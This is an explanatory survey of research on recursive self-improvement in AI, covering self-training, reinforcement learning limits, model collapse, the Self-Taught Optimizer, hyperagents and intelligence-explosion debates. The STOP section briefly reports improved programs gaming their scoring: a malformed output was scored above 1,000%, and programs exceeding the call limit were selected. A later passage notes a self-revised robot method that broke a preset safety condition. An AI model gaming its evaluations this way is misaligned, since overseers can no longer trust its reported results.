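Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Suppose a program simulates $10^{44}$ competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner can't be more complex than the code for the contest, however impressive it is. Random changes to its genes would raise its complexity but probably kill it. An increase in complexity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for greater ability.

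He accepts that there are things a closed program can never do, such as learn to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. But he thinks opening the system would hardly help, since a program that received the answers from outside could not verify them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related result that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot leave its existing class of computation by revising itself. These limits are far above human ability, so they have little bearing on whether a program could become the best chemist in the world.

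*contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* adds that a program can improve by finding a faster program that does the same job. Speed matters for capabilities because a system can't, in practice, do a task that would take it a thousand years.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to measure what computation adds. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Roughly, one finds the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that limit, and counts the bits needed to describe the model. The remaining bits, which describe what the model can't predict, count as noise.

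They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A simple rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, the result looked random, and the models learned almost nothing. With rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how much one can learn from running it. Go presumably resembles rule 54 in having a great deal of structure to learn.

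Computation can't replace information about the world, however. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make this distinction using the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing observations can't yield more information about their source than the observations contained. A program with no outside input could get better at mathematics by computing for longer, but it could never find out whether a particular bridge has rusted unless its data already held the answer in some form. A sensor reading, a failed experiment or a reply from a person can supply the missing information.

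### Making existing abilities more reliable

A language model's abilities are harder to trace, because the model starts with an enormous amount of human writing. Even learning to imitate that writing can teach the model to do things the writers didn't do. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery novelist may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that learns to predict the murderer's name at the end has to work it out from the clues.

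Researchers disagree about the effect of training a model further on its own answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that such training can't create information the model lacks. They attribute its success to "hidden knowledge", which the model has but can't easily produce in its answers. A language model writes an answer one small piece at a time. It can quickly calculate how probable a complete answer is, but finding the most probable one might require checking more answers than any computer could list.

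Huang and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the answers that it scores most highly itself:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r_{\text{self}}$ is the score that it gives the answer, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the sharpened model. In the simplest version, the original model writes $N$ answers to each question, and training teaches it to produce the top-scoring one straight away. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often raised accuracy, even with no outside check.

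Self-training depends on the model being better at judging answers than at producing them. It also depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, meaning the original model must already produce good answers often enough for training to find some. But they prove that one kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model deliberately explores unusual answers, can succeed without coverage. So in their theory, self-training isn't always limited to answers the model already gives fairly often.

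### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every 100 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

where $p$ is its chance on a single attempt. With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this comes to about 63%. Now suppose that training raises the chance on a single attempt to 60%. The trained model needs six attempts to be at least 99% sure of a success, while the original needed 459.

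The model has gained a capability in practice, even though it could in principle already solve the problem. If each attempt costs a dollar, the average cost of a solution falls from $100 to about $1.70. The difference is even bigger if nobody can check the answers, because one right answer among 100 is useless to someone who can't identify it.

The gap between the original and trained models widens on longer tasks. If a task has ten steps of this difficulty and the model can't check its work until the end, the original model succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts and the trained one about once in 165. But if the original model could check its work after every step, it could repeat each step until it got it right, and would finish after about 1,000 step attempts in total.

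The phrase "in principle" is also imprecise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether an ability was already present therefore depends on how many attempts one counts.

### Trained models against their starting points

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a model writes answers, a program marks them, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. They gave each version the same problems and counted how many it solved at least once in $k$ attempts.

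The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, one original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming problems and in problems that include pictures.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Say the original model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But over 100 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. In one of the real training runs, the share of training problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the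 share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the model's reasoning on the hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. In programming, a solution has to pass a set of tests, which is almost impossible by chance. The original models also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly changed how often those solutions appeared.

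Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues examined did better than the original model at every number of attempts tested. But it learned from a stronger model, so the result doesn't explain how that stronger model got its abilities.

### Evidence that training can go further

Yue and colleagues' findings are good evidence about the training they tested. The models had at most 32 billion weights, most answered in a single reply, and the researchers left open whether much longer training would change the result. They suggest that the models may have explored too little of the vast space of possible texts, or may have needed to act in an environment over several turns.

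In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers tested longer training by running a model with 1.5 billion weights through more than 2,000 training steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt, and the number of problems it could solve grew most where the original had been weakest. Failing every attempt at one problem doesn't prove that the original lacked the ability, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem still fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation when the original fails every attempt across a whole set of problems.

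The difference from Go helps explain why the results conflict. When two copies of a Go program play each other, one of them wins, so even random play gives them something to learn from. But a model that gets every attempt at a mathematics problem wrong learns nothing from right-or-wrong marks. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per problem in their own training runs. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about one set of eight in 13 contains a correct answer, and if the chance is one in a million, about one set in 125,000 does.

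One way around this is a curriculum, which orders training problems, usually from easy to hard. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until correct answers start to appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can carry a model beyond its starting point. If so, sharpening and discovery are less distinct than the debate suggests, because a series of small gains in reliability could lead to a solution the original model would never have produced in any practical number of attempts.

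Other work from 2026 is more cautious about self-improvement without outside help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that theory permits only bounded gains unless a system keeps getting outside resources or has some ingredient that current designs lack. It counts computing power as an outside resource, along with data and contact with an environment, so AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training are not an exception. The survey also cites an impossibility result by Zenil and colleagues, but in their revised paper they argue more narrowly that a system doesn't improve by copying its own output. They consider the leading models of 2026 better candidates for improvement because these models also build and test explicit programs.

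### Training on unfiltered output

Copying is what happens when a model writes text and the next model trains to imitate all of it. If $Q$ is the original model's distribution of outputs and $R$ is the successor's, the average loss in training is

$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first part, the entropy of $Q$, measures how varied the original outputs are, and the successor can't change it. The second part measures how much $R$ differs from $Q$ and is zero only when the two are the same. Zenil and colleagues point out that the best possible successor is therefore an exact copy.

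Real successors do worse, because they train on a limited sample. If the model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts writes 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that none is correct. A successor that reproduced the frequencies in that sample would never solve the problem, and neither would its own successors. Repeated losses of this kind are called model collapse. Rare outputs disappear first, and the rest become more and more alike.

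Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity declines in a simplified model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly. They measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation loses $1/N$ of this diversity, where $N$ is the sample size. With 100 outputs per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations, and eventually, by chance, every output is the same. A neural network doesn't copy frequencies exactly, so the formula is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting its speed.

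Fresh data from outside can prevent this, even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Suppose the share is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. If one ignores sampling errors, only 1% of the original model's error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The outcome depends on the total influence of the outside data over time. Continuing to train on the old human data, or correcting the generated data before training on it, can also prevent the decline.

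AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million of its own games without collapsing, because it learned from a search that found better moves than its network did alone, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Proof checkers and speed tests can likewise check results in mathematics and code.

A new area of science has no such check at the start. Zenil and colleagues describe a system that studies a new physical process and has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build, and which apparent patterns come from the instruments. The system would have to help invent the tests that could prove it wrong, which takes much broader competence than playing Go.

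## When one improvement makes the next one easier

In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent made every edit. The agents it edited became better programmers, but the editor did not improve, so the improvement was repeated rather than recursive. Improvement is recursive only if a change that the system keeps also alters how it finds or tests later changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, adds that the system must use the altered procedure to produce later successors, so a better search method that it writes down but never uses doesn't count.

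In few AI systems does one improvement make the next one easier. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act through real or simulated bodies, finds that most of the work it covers produces agents that improve themselves but seldom change how they improve. AlphaGo Zero is a limited example of one improvement helping the next, because each new network improved the search that trained its successor.

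Altering the procedure isn't enough to make later improvements easier, since the new procedure may be worse than the old one.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, treats producing a better system as a task like any other and asks how much work it takes. A system shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. It must help to produce its successor, so that changing some part of it would change how production goes. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information. For the case of less work, the condition is

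$$w_{r_{t+1}}(q, \lambda) < w_{r_t}(q, \lambda)$$

where

- $r_t$ is the system in generation $t$, and $r_{t+1}$ is the successor it helped to produce;
- $q$ is the size of the improvement, measured against the system that makes it;
- $\lambda$ is the limit on how much outside information the system may receive for the task;
- $w$ is the least work with which the system can make the improvement.

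Suppose a system needs 100 hours of computing to produce a successor that makes 10% fewer errors. If the successor can cut its own errors by another 10% in 80 hours, there is recursive gain. If it needs 130 hours, the system is still improving, but the second improvement is harder than the first. Sunehag reserves "recursive improvement" for a chain in which every generation shows a gain over the one before.

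Improvements of the same size can't keep getting easier forever. If the first takes 1,000 steps, the number of steps needed for another of that size can fall at most 999 times before it reaches one. A longer chain has to produce larger improvements or use a different amount of outside information.

Progress can also speed up without any recursive gain. If an improvement takes twice as much work as the last one but the laboratory has four times as many machines, the improvement arrives in half the time. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. Suppose one model generation takes 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of computing, and the next takes 40 and 5,000. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, development gets faster, even though the new generation needs five times as much computing.

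### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program to improve code, then ran it on its own code. The language models they used are long out of date, but the experiment is still one of the clearest examples of one improvement making the next easier.

They call such a program an improver. It receives a solution $s$ to some task, a function $u$ that scores solutions, and access to a language model $L$, and it returns a new solution, $I(u, s, L)$. The first improver simply asked the model for several better versions, scored them all and returned the best. To run it on itself, the researchers needed a way to score improvers. They used the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of practice tasks $D$:

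$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

In each round, the current improver then receives its own code as the solution to improve:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The practice task was a puzzle about rows of ten bits. Each row has a label showing whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new rows. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. The researchers then took one of the better improvers and tried it on five other tasks without further changes:

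| New task | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network so as to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string problem from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 proposed several ways to search. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and builds on each of them. Others combined old solutions into new ones, improved a program one function at a time, or used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. These are textbook methods, but GPT-4 applied some of them to language models without published examples to learn from. Its training data ended in 2021, and researchers did not publish a similar use of tree search until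 2023.

The weaker models made the improver worse on average. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was crude or wrong. One idea was to change random pieces of text, with a small chance of changing each line. If that chance is 2%, a ten-line solution stays unchanged about 82% of the time, but a hundred-line improver stays unchanged only about 13% of the time. The method therefore did little harm to the puzzle solutions but a lot to the program meant to improve them. With Mixtral, an open model, the improver got worse more slowly because most of the changes had little effect.

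The first improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it tried more complicated solutions that ran out of time, but only GPT-4 went on to improve.

The researchers also had to guard against misleading scores. One improved program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't enforce the limit on calls to the model, programs that exceeded it scored higher, so the improver selected them.

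Zelikman and colleagues say that this isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also didn't measure recursive gain directly. Their score measures how well an improver does on other tasks, and they point out that an improver can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine worked for coding partly because editing an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. The step that decided what to improve was also fixed, and its designers had written it with coding in mind. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, while the meta agent edits the program, including its own code.

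At first, the task agent made a single call to a language model and returned the reply. The meta agent could run commands and edit files. It received the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, with an instruction to make any changes it chose. The system kept old versions in an archive, as the earlier one had.

The new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, raising the share of tasks solved in the full Polyglot collection from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers then ran it on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot training, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking, and were then tested on writing one that got the robot's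 body as high off the ground as possible, which works best if the robot jumps.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

These are medians of five runs. The full system significantly outperformed every other version in the table except the one people had adapted by hand, and that difference could be due to chance.

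The rise in the paper-review score from zero to 0.710 overstates what the system learned. The starting agent scored zero because its replies were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half of the decisions right, so much of the rise came from learning to answer in the required format. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630. Still, the original meta agent usually failed to fix even the format in 100 rounds, so the edited versions were clearly better at finding changes that worked.

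The most informative experiment tested whether this skill carried over to a new field. Zhang and colleagues gave agents from the paper-review and robot runs 50 rounds to produce a grader for solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed during these rounds, so the result measured how good it already was at improving task agents.

| What they carried over | Gain in grading score after 50 rounds |
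|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Over the earlier runs, it had acquired code to track scores across generations and a memory of what it had tried. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining the two. Such notes are useful for any task. By contrast, agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on mathematics grading.

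This comes close to a direct test of recursive gain. The edited meta agent produced a much larger improvement than the original when both started from the same task agent and ran for the same number of rounds. The comparison isn't exact, because a round of the edited agent may use more computing than a round of the original. It also compares only the end of a run with its beginning, so it doesn't show a gain in every generation. Grading also has the same format problem as paper review, so the original meta agent looks worse than it would on a task it could at least begin.

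A second experiment let the system keep editing its meta agent while it worked on mathematics grading. After 200 rounds, the head start from the carried-over agents had almost disappeared. Runs that began with them reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, tasks and tests stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

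### Other systems that edit their own method

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores the improvement procedure as a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when the skill's description looks relevant. The agent follows this skill, called the meta-skill, to write and revise skills for particular tasks, and to revise the meta-skill itself. A new version of the meta-skill scores well if the skills written with it improve a lot on their starting versions. This score measures the ability to improve more directly than the Self-Taught Optimizer's score did.

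The researchers refined the meta-skill on tasks from several fields and then reused it on 83 tasks in eight domains. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of the tasks with the refined meta-skill and 55.9% with the original, a difference of about four tasks. With skills written by people, they passed 56.4%. Refining the meta-skill helped a little across many tasks, but this comparison doesn't show whether a second round would be easier than the first. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes a similar design, in which an agent rewrites its own skills and plans while its underlying model stays the same.

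*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) applied a stricter test to a simulated robot arm. A language model controlled the arm, and the system could change only the text the model read. In 99 trials on unfamiliar kinds of task, the best revisions led to between 18 and 42 more successes than the original text. They also saved resources, mostly by needing 14 to 26% fewer calls to the model, but this saving didn't carry over to the one other model tested.

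The researchers then let the system rewrite the method it used to make these revisions. It first filled the method with operating instructions for this robot arm, which might help with the arm but not with finding improvements. The researchers added a rule that the method must apply to any robot, and the system then found one rewrite that passed its tests. They compared the old and new methods from the same starting text with the same budget. The new method scored higher, but three runs of each were too few to rule out chance, and its robots touched the table in two trials, which broke a safety condition set in advance.

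### A set of reachable changes that keeps growing

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, propose that such systems level off because an agent's gains must shrink while the set of changes it can reach stays the same. To keep improving at a steady rate, the agent needs that set to keep growing.

Their argument starts from a score $V$ with a maximum of 1. If $z_0$ is the first draft and $\eta_t$ is the gain in round $t$, then

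$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V(z_0)$$

If the highest possible score is 1, a draft that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so the gains from each round must eventually approach zero. This is true whatever changes the agent can reach, even if it can write any program. The proposal is only interesting for goals without a highest score, such as making discoveries. For those goals, a growing set of reachable changes is necessary to keep the gains from shrinking, but it is not sufficient, because each new change might add less than the last.

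Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting an agent's scaffold can enlarge the set of improvements it can make, even if the language model stays fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. They assume that the model still sets an upper limit on what the agent can do. Running more agents and choosing the best answer doesn't raise that limit, since the result can be no better than the best agent's answer.

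Their own data fit the proposal but don't test it. In an experiment with 55 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, and a weaker model's gains fell similarly. But the agent solved the easy tasks first, which would shrink the gains even if it were becoming able to solve harder ones. The amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved change to the next, both in 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming and in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. General intelligence evidently doesn't prevent this decline, so a similar decline in an AI system isn't evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

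A better experiment would hold the model fixed and give it progressively more powerful scaffolds, ending with one that lets it build and keep its own tools. If the proposal is right, only this last agent could keep solving new kinds of task during a run. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the experiment but haven't run it. The hyperagent results support part of the idea, because new code around the same model let it find improvements that it hadn't found within 50 rounds using the old code. Its abilities might not have kept growing, though. The runs with and without a head start finished at almost the same score, as one would expect if both were nearing a common limit.

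### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group that built the hyperagents, offer a different explanation in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes.

Von Neumann described a machine that builds copies of itself. It has a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints, and a controller. Given a blueprint of all three parts, the machine can build a complete copy of itself and attach a copy of the blueprint to it. A change to the blueprint passes to later generations, so the descendants can become more complex than the original.

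The equivalent for software relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable rule $f$ that turns one program into another, there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

which means that $e$ behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does. Now let $f$ simulate a program for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version. The theorem guarantees a program that does all this to its own code. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that recursive self-modification can continue only if the first system has this structure. They prove a narrower result, that a self-contained program able to direct changes to every part of itself must contain a full description of itself and a way to interpret it.

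Self-reference of this kind requires very little intelligence. A one-line program can print its own source code without understanding what the code is for. Evaluating the simulation and choosing a good change do require competence, but the theorem assumes that the program has some procedure for both. A program could therefore cross a threshold of self-reference without having general intelligence.

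Zhang and colleagues argue that current models fall short, citing experiments on how well language models know themselves, but the results conflict. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour did, while a study of 21 models found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have only fragments of self-knowledge. They don't show that this is why most self-improvement loops soon level off. Weak evaluators or a lack of fresh data could also be the cause.

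Some evidence also counts against the conjecture as an account of what recursion needs in practice. The hyperagents could read their scaffold's code but had no description of the model's weights, and they still got better at producing improvements. Human developers routinely train better models without being able to explain what the old models' weights do. They change the data or the training code and measure the result, and an AI system could do the same. No experiment has tested whether a system could keep improving indefinitely without fuller knowledge of itself.

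### Competence at one task

For recursive gain, a system only needs to be good at improving systems of its own kind. Sunehag gives an example with almost no breadth. A program searches an unsorted catalogue for particular strings of ones and zeros. As it searches, it splits the entries by their first bit, then by their second, and so on, and keeps both halves of every split. Later searches can then start with one of these smaller groups instead of the whole catalogue. With a suitable series of requests, each round makes two more strings quick to find and takes less work than the previous one. Undoing the first split made in a round removes the next round's saving, which shows that the saving comes from the earlier work. The series is finite and the program only searches, but it meets the definition over several generations.

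This example shows that recursive self-improvement, as Sunehag defines it, does not require general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about systems that acquire important new capabilities, because sorting a catalogue is easy to improve in a well-understood way. An agent built on a language model is harder to improve because its meta agent has to read test results, work out why something failed, write code and decide what to try next. All the systems above that did this relied on broadly trained models.

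That breadth may be necessary, or it may just be how developers currently obtain these skills. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't show which, since GPT-4 was both more general and better at programming. The evidence from the hyperagents is more specific. A memory of past attempts and a way to compare results helped them in a new field, while skill at judging papers or training robots added little. A system that improves other systems in many fields needs methods that work across those fields, even if it can't do the work of any of them well. One that improves only itself could need far less, depending on how complicated it is.

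## Can a narrow self-improving system become general?

Sunehag's search program can only get faster at finding strings in its catalogue. A program that improves its own code might be different, because everything else it does also runs on code. If better programming led to better planning, vision and conversation, a narrow programming system could become generally intelligent. This is the most ambitious form of the production claim. People who think self-improvement could produce general intelligence still disagree about how much ability the system would need at the start.

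### What a seed AI starts with

A seed AI is designed to understand and change itself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) does not think a narrow program could be one. He calls recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI" and spends most of the paper on the general intelligence he thinks has to come first.

In his view, intelligence comes from many specialised parts that work only in combination, like the organs of a body. He sorts them into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A seed could have a crude version of each level but not leave one out, so it would begin as "a complete but imbecilic mind". It would then develop from weak to strong general intelligence, without ever having been narrow.

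Yudkowsky expected a program without this foundation to remain an optimising compiler, which rewrites code without changing the method the code uses. A more advanced AI would understand what a piece of code is for, so it could replace one method with another that does the same job. After that it could invent its own methods, and eventually trace how a particular line of code contributes to its overall intelligence. No AI in 2002 could even understand what code was for, but the language models that edited the Darwin Gödel Machine did so routinely.

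He thought an AI's skill at programming would spread to other areas because the AI could use it to rewrite the software that all its talents depend on. If it wrote itself a better memory, for instance, it might improve at everything that uses memory. Human programmers develop their skill from talent and experience, but they can't use it to rewrite the brains that their talents come from.

This argument works only if the abilities share machinery that the system can change. AlphaZero's abilities did not, because it had a separate network for each game. All the abilities of an agent built on a language model do share machinery, but most of it is in the model's weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only the scaffold around the model.

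Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could overtake people at programming while still behind them overall. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter because people have no sense for code comparable to sight, and an AI could have one built in. But he expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work at first, while the AI improved small parts of itself, as judged by simple measures the programmers supplied. One improvement might let the AI improve the same part a second time, but it might not manage a third.

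### Starting from a simple algorithm

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes starting from an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple process that would produce general AI by learning nearly everything itself. Clune contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them in one machine.

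The algorithm would have to automate the design of neural networks and their learning rules, and the creation of environments for them to learn in. The environments matter most for breadth, because a system that invented its own tasks could keep moving on to new ones, which AlphaGo Zero could not do. Clune considered creating environments the hardest part, and in 2019 researchers had hardly begun to work on it.

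He supports the proposal with the history of machine learning. Early researchers tried to program computer vision by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let the computer learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let it learn the whole system, which performed better and could be applied to many more visual tasks. By 2019, a search program had designed the networks with the best results on two standard tests of image recognition.

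Clune's other argument is that the approach has already worked once, when evolution produced the human mind. Evolution is good evidence that an unintelligent process can create a general intelligence. But it took what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how researchers could get the same result with much less. Yudkowsky points out that one reason it took so much is that evolution can't make two changes at once that are useful together but harmful separately, which human designers do all the time.

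Evolution is weaker evidence that a narrow system can become general. Natural selection produced general intelligence in humans but never became general itself. We also can't infer from our own existence how often such a process succeeds, because we wouldn't exist to observe it if it had failed. Clune suggests that AI-generating algorithms might help answer how often general intelligence follows narrow intelligence.

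### Whether there is one ability to improve

In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson makes fun of the idea that intelligence is one thing a system could increase. He imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, and who soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" covers too many different things for one theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same. It means having a great many useful capabilities, so making something broadly smarter requires improving a wide range of them, which is rarely quick or easy.

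He allows one exception, which is that removing an artificial handicap can look like a general increase in intelligence. For example, if a drug has left a person barely able to think, taking them off it can improve many of their abilities at once.

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers a similar objection by arguing that an intelligence explosion needs intelligence to exist only "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". Physical fitness is a fuzzy concept too. It isn't one quantity, but a person who takes up running will probably also find it easier to climb stairs, though they won't get better at archery. So the reply shows that it makes sense to talk about raising intelligence, but not that improving one ability would improve the others. How closely the abilities are linked is an empirical question, which Chalmers's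 proof also left open.

There is some evidence that one change can improve many abilities. People have much the same brain structures as other primates, yet they can fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, which natural selection never rewarded. Neural networks have also replaced separate hand-built methods for vision, speech and translation, so at least one idea has improved AI across a wide range of tasks. Hanson said only that such ideas are rare. People also trained networks for each of these tasks, so the networks didn't become good at all of them by practising one.

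### Whether intelligence depends on its situation

Chollet objects to the word "general" in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that intelligence is always specialised for a particular situation. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.

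Chollet first appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems, and that it is full of patterns. Suppose that several programs have to predict the flips of a coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails,

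$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. The first program is good at predicting one particular coin, while Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person can notice other patterns too, such as a coin alternating between heads and tails. So some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns, even if they would all do equally badly if every sequence were equally likely.

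This is a good answer to the theorem, but it also shows why a narrow system may stay narrow. After a million flips of a coin that alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule still gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip. Each flip changes the counts but not the rule, so more experience never makes it more general. A narrow learner can become general only if something changes how it learns.

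Chollet also argues that a mind can't develop apart from its body, upbringing and culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of a new situation, but sees no reason to think it needs much. He suggests that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in a few days, about as long as AlphaGo Zero took to learn Go.

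He then suggests that a more general system could teach itself to reason or do science as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. He says human civilisation also taught itself, without outside help. But AlphaGo Zero got its feedback from the rules of Go, and people got theirs from the physical world. A system that taught itself to reason in general would need many kinds of tests. Chollet is probably right that intelligence can't grow far without a richer environment, but Clune wants the algorithm to create the environments too, so this isn't an argument against him.

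### A collection of specialised services

Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could become general without any single system being general. AI research consists largely of narrow technical tasks, such as designing networks and choosing training settings. By 2018, programs could outperform people at some of this work. Drexler expects people to automate more and more of these tasks, so that AI technology as a whole improves faster even if no program modifies itself. The result would be a collection of services that covers every task people want done, including developing new services. A long report the following year set out this view in full.

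Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to perform. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The expert could still solve those problems after losing the ability to learn. A collection of services could therefore be competent at everything even if no single service could learn everything.

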